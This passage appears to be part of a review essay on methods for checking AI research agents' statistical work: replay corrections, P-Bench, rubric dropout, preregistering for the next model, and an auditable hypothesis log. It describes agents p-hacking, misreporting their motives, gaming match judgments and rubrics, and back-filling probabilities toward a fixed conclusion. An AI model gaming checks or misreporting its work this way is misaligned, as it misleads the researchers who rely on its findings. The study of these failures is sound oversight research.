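An agent that tries 300 analyses and reports the most striking one could pass a reversal test easily, since it follows the data all too closely. The replay correction developed by Gunsilius and colleagues addresses this problem. It starts after the agent has chosen an analysis and reported a p value:

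1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size, and run the agent's finished program on them. This is cheap.
2. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p value is at least as small as the one the agent reported, and the rest.
3. Restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with its original instructions, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again.
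4. Calculate the selection multiplier, which is how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks favourable than it is overall, and multiply the reported p value by it.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. On replay, it chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. If there is no real effect, a p value this small occurs in 3% of datasets, so the agent would choose the analysis 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2 = 21.2% of the time. The multiplier is 0.6/0.212, or about 2.8, so the corrected p value is about 0.085. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the multiplier would be 1 and the p value would stay at 0.03.

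A Bonferroni correction requires a count of the analyses the agent might have reported, and agents got this count badly wrong. The replay correction depends on neither this count nor the agent's account of its motives. In the immigration analysis, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, despite its note to the contrary.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial selector whose behaviour they knew exactly. Given six outcomes with no real effects, it picked the one with the smallest p value 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random. The selected p value then falls below 5% in 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶) = 22% of cases. They also tested the correction on Luna in the simulated trials with no effect. They report that it lowered the high rates of false findings in their simulations to near 5%.

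That result depends on several assumptions. The p value must be valid for an analysis chosen in advance, the people or clusters in the data must be independent, and the agent must choose the analysis often enough for the replays to catch it. Nobody may revise the instructions after seeing the data. The agent must also respond to small datasets roughly as it does to the full one, which is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose another outcome shows a real effect three standard errors from zero among 2,000 people. Among 200 people, the same effect will typically be only about 0.95 standard errors from zero, so the agent might notice it in the full data but not in the subsamples. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that more replays would not fix this.

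Replays also take a lot of time. Correcting the findings from 102 datasets based on published economics studies took about 240 replays each. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

The easiest honest way for an agent to pass is to choose its analysis without regard to the results, which is what a statistician would want. But the method relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to judge whether two descriptions match. An agent that called every pair a match would appear to choose the same analysis every time, so its multiplier would be 1 and the method would correct nothing. Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a better model review the matches when the agent is weak. That review would also be sensible whenever the agent has an incentive to pass.

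A consistent choice can also be wrong. An agent that always missed the change of head teachers in the tutoring example would also have a multiplier of 1.

### Is the inference right where we know the answer?

The most direct way to catch a wrong method is to set problems that someone has already solved. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a question and a dataset but no method, and must report a p value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The researchers obtained each reference answer by rerunning or reconstructing an expert analysis, and reviewers trained in statistics checked every task.

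The task in one example is to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity. A few extreme cases make an ordinary linear regression highly significant, but a rank-based test, which limits their influence, shows no significant association. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme cases but ran the linear regression anyway. A grader with a checklist could have given it credit for looking for outliers, but P-Bench marked its conclusion wrong.

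Miao and colleagues also trained an agent, Fisher-R1, on simulated problems, where the program that generates the data can calculate the reference answer too. They gave no reward for the choice of method, because several methods may be defensible. If p is the agent's answer and p* the reference answer, they converted each to a z score, the number of standard errors from zero that corresponds to it, and set

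reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 if the conclusion is right,

with z scores capped at 5. If the reference p value is 0.20, an agent that reports 0.15 earns about 0.87, and one that reports 0.01 and rejects the null earns about 0.25. An agent earned nothing unless it also produced some reasoning, code and a readable answer.

Before this stage, the model had learned to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all following a fixed workflow that included exploring the data and checking assumptions. The table shows how each stage affected the smaller version of Fisher-R1, with results averaged over three attempts at each task.

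| Training | Right conclusion, easy tasks | Right conclusion, hard tasks | Also close to the reference p value, easy tasks | Also close to the reference p value, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 38% | 36% | 13% |
| Imitation only | 52% | 34% | 30% | 14% |
| Reward only | 82% | 52% | 44% | 25% |
| Imitation, then reward | 87% | 63% | 66% | 31% |

Imitating a careful workflow mostly made the model worse at first, but it gave the model habits that later training could use. This is good evidence that rewarding right answers can restore some of the function of those steps.

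Much of what the trained model learned, though, was how to finish tasks. In a comparison of single runs on all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36. Among the remaining runs, the share of answers that met the stricter standard rose only from 52% to 54%. The trained model may have been completing harder tasks, which would hide some progress, and it did choose fewer wrong methods. On data to which the researchers had added errors or other irregularities, it met the stricter standard only 23% of the time. Even the larger Fisher-R1 reached the right conclusion on 66% of hard tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

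Simulated problems are easy to produce, while those in P-Bench took a lot of reproduction and review. Both need a reference answer, so neither can directly check a new finding. An agent could also do well by learning which test usually goes with which kind of question. More worryingly, every task ends with a verdict at the 5% level. Miao and colleagues say that P-Bench doesn't assess the choice of threshold, corrections for multiple tests or whether an effect is large enough to matter. An agent could therefore master P-Bench by calculating correctly while still performing the null ritual.

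### Can criteria be made unpredictable?

An agent that can't know which criteria will count may have less reason to learn a trick for each one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, all answers to the same question were graded on the same criteria. As in the earlier experiments at Scale AI, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and a stronger model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them separately to find false credits.

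The method adds no calls to the grader, and it helped. Late in training, the largest science model's average score from the stronger model was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, the scores were 28.2% and 30.1%. Dropping half the criteria made no difference for the smallest model in medicine.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The ordinary model's peak of 67.5%, around step 200, was well above both late averages. A developer who could run the stronger grader occasionally would do better to stop training early.

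Yang and colleagues' mathematics suggests that the benefit is limited because dropout, on average, leaves the direction of the reward unchanged and only makes it noisier. A model that earns credit for an empty safety warning half the time still has a reason to write one. Repeated criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block improved the scores further.

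Unpredictable grading might work better if graders checked fewer steps and examined them more closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten steps share a reward equally and a quick check passes careful work five percentage points more often than ritual work. Doing one step carefully then gains the agent 0.5% of the reward on average. If the grader instead picks one step at random, bases the whole reward on it, and examines it closely enough to pass careful work 90 points more often, doing any one step carefully gains 9% on average. Under Rubric Dropout, however, the grader examines the remaining criteria no more closely than before.

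### Can choices be fixed in advance?

Ordinary preregistration protects a study best when the data don't exist yet. That condition is hard to meet when researchers label data with a language model, because they can try different prompts until the labels give the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which models qualify, then running everything on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune the prompt to that model because it hasn't been released when they register.

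Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. In the other, they judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. They also preregistered an experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20.

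Luck could explain much of the result for calories. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day for at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Coin tosses would reach that level about 31% of the time, so they would fail to repeat it about 69% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the result for peer reviews, since a good model should attribute almost none of them to AI. Even when a result is due to luck, the protocol keeps it out of a paper if it vanishes on the next model.

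Researchers must wait for the next model, which may also be worse at the task. Thomas and colleagues therefore provide a template in which researchers set requirements for price, benchmark scores and invalid answers, so that an outsider can decide whether a new model qualifies. A rule such as "a capable model from a leading company" would let the researcher choose among several, much as vague plans left room for choice to psychologists who wanted a badge. She could also register several prompts separately and report whichever one works. If each false effect has an independent 27% chance of persisting with the new model, at least one of five will persist 79% of the time. A false effect may also persist because the old and new models share a bias, even if the researcher is honest.

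### Does keeping a record improve the conclusion?

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often collect evidence without using it. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried to correct this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that requires an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and it can't delete earlier entries.

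They tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors, and why. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered that to 0.14 after testing. It refined the explanation, gave the new version a probability of 0.58, and refuted that version too. A materials scientist can follow this history and check the calculations behind it more easily than by searching through thousands of lines of unstructured notes.

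Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared an agent using the protocol with an ordinary planning agent built on the same model, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the protocol agent usually followed new evidence with an update. This comparison is nearly circular, because the protocol gave its agent a tool for updating beliefs and the researchers counted use of that tool as an update. They didn't compare the quality of the two agents' conclusions. The protocol agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but the planning agent might have done just as well.

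This check would be the easiest of all these to satisfy by ritual, since the agent itself chooses the probabilities and certifies the evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about those hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. An agent rewarded for a complete record could settle on its conclusion and then enter probabilities that rise towards it.

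They suggest having programs or an independent agent check the evidence. A developer could also combine the protocol with Zhang and Li's method. Because the record shows which result supposedly changed which belief, she could restart the agent just before that result arrived, give it the opposite result, and see whether the probability still goes up.
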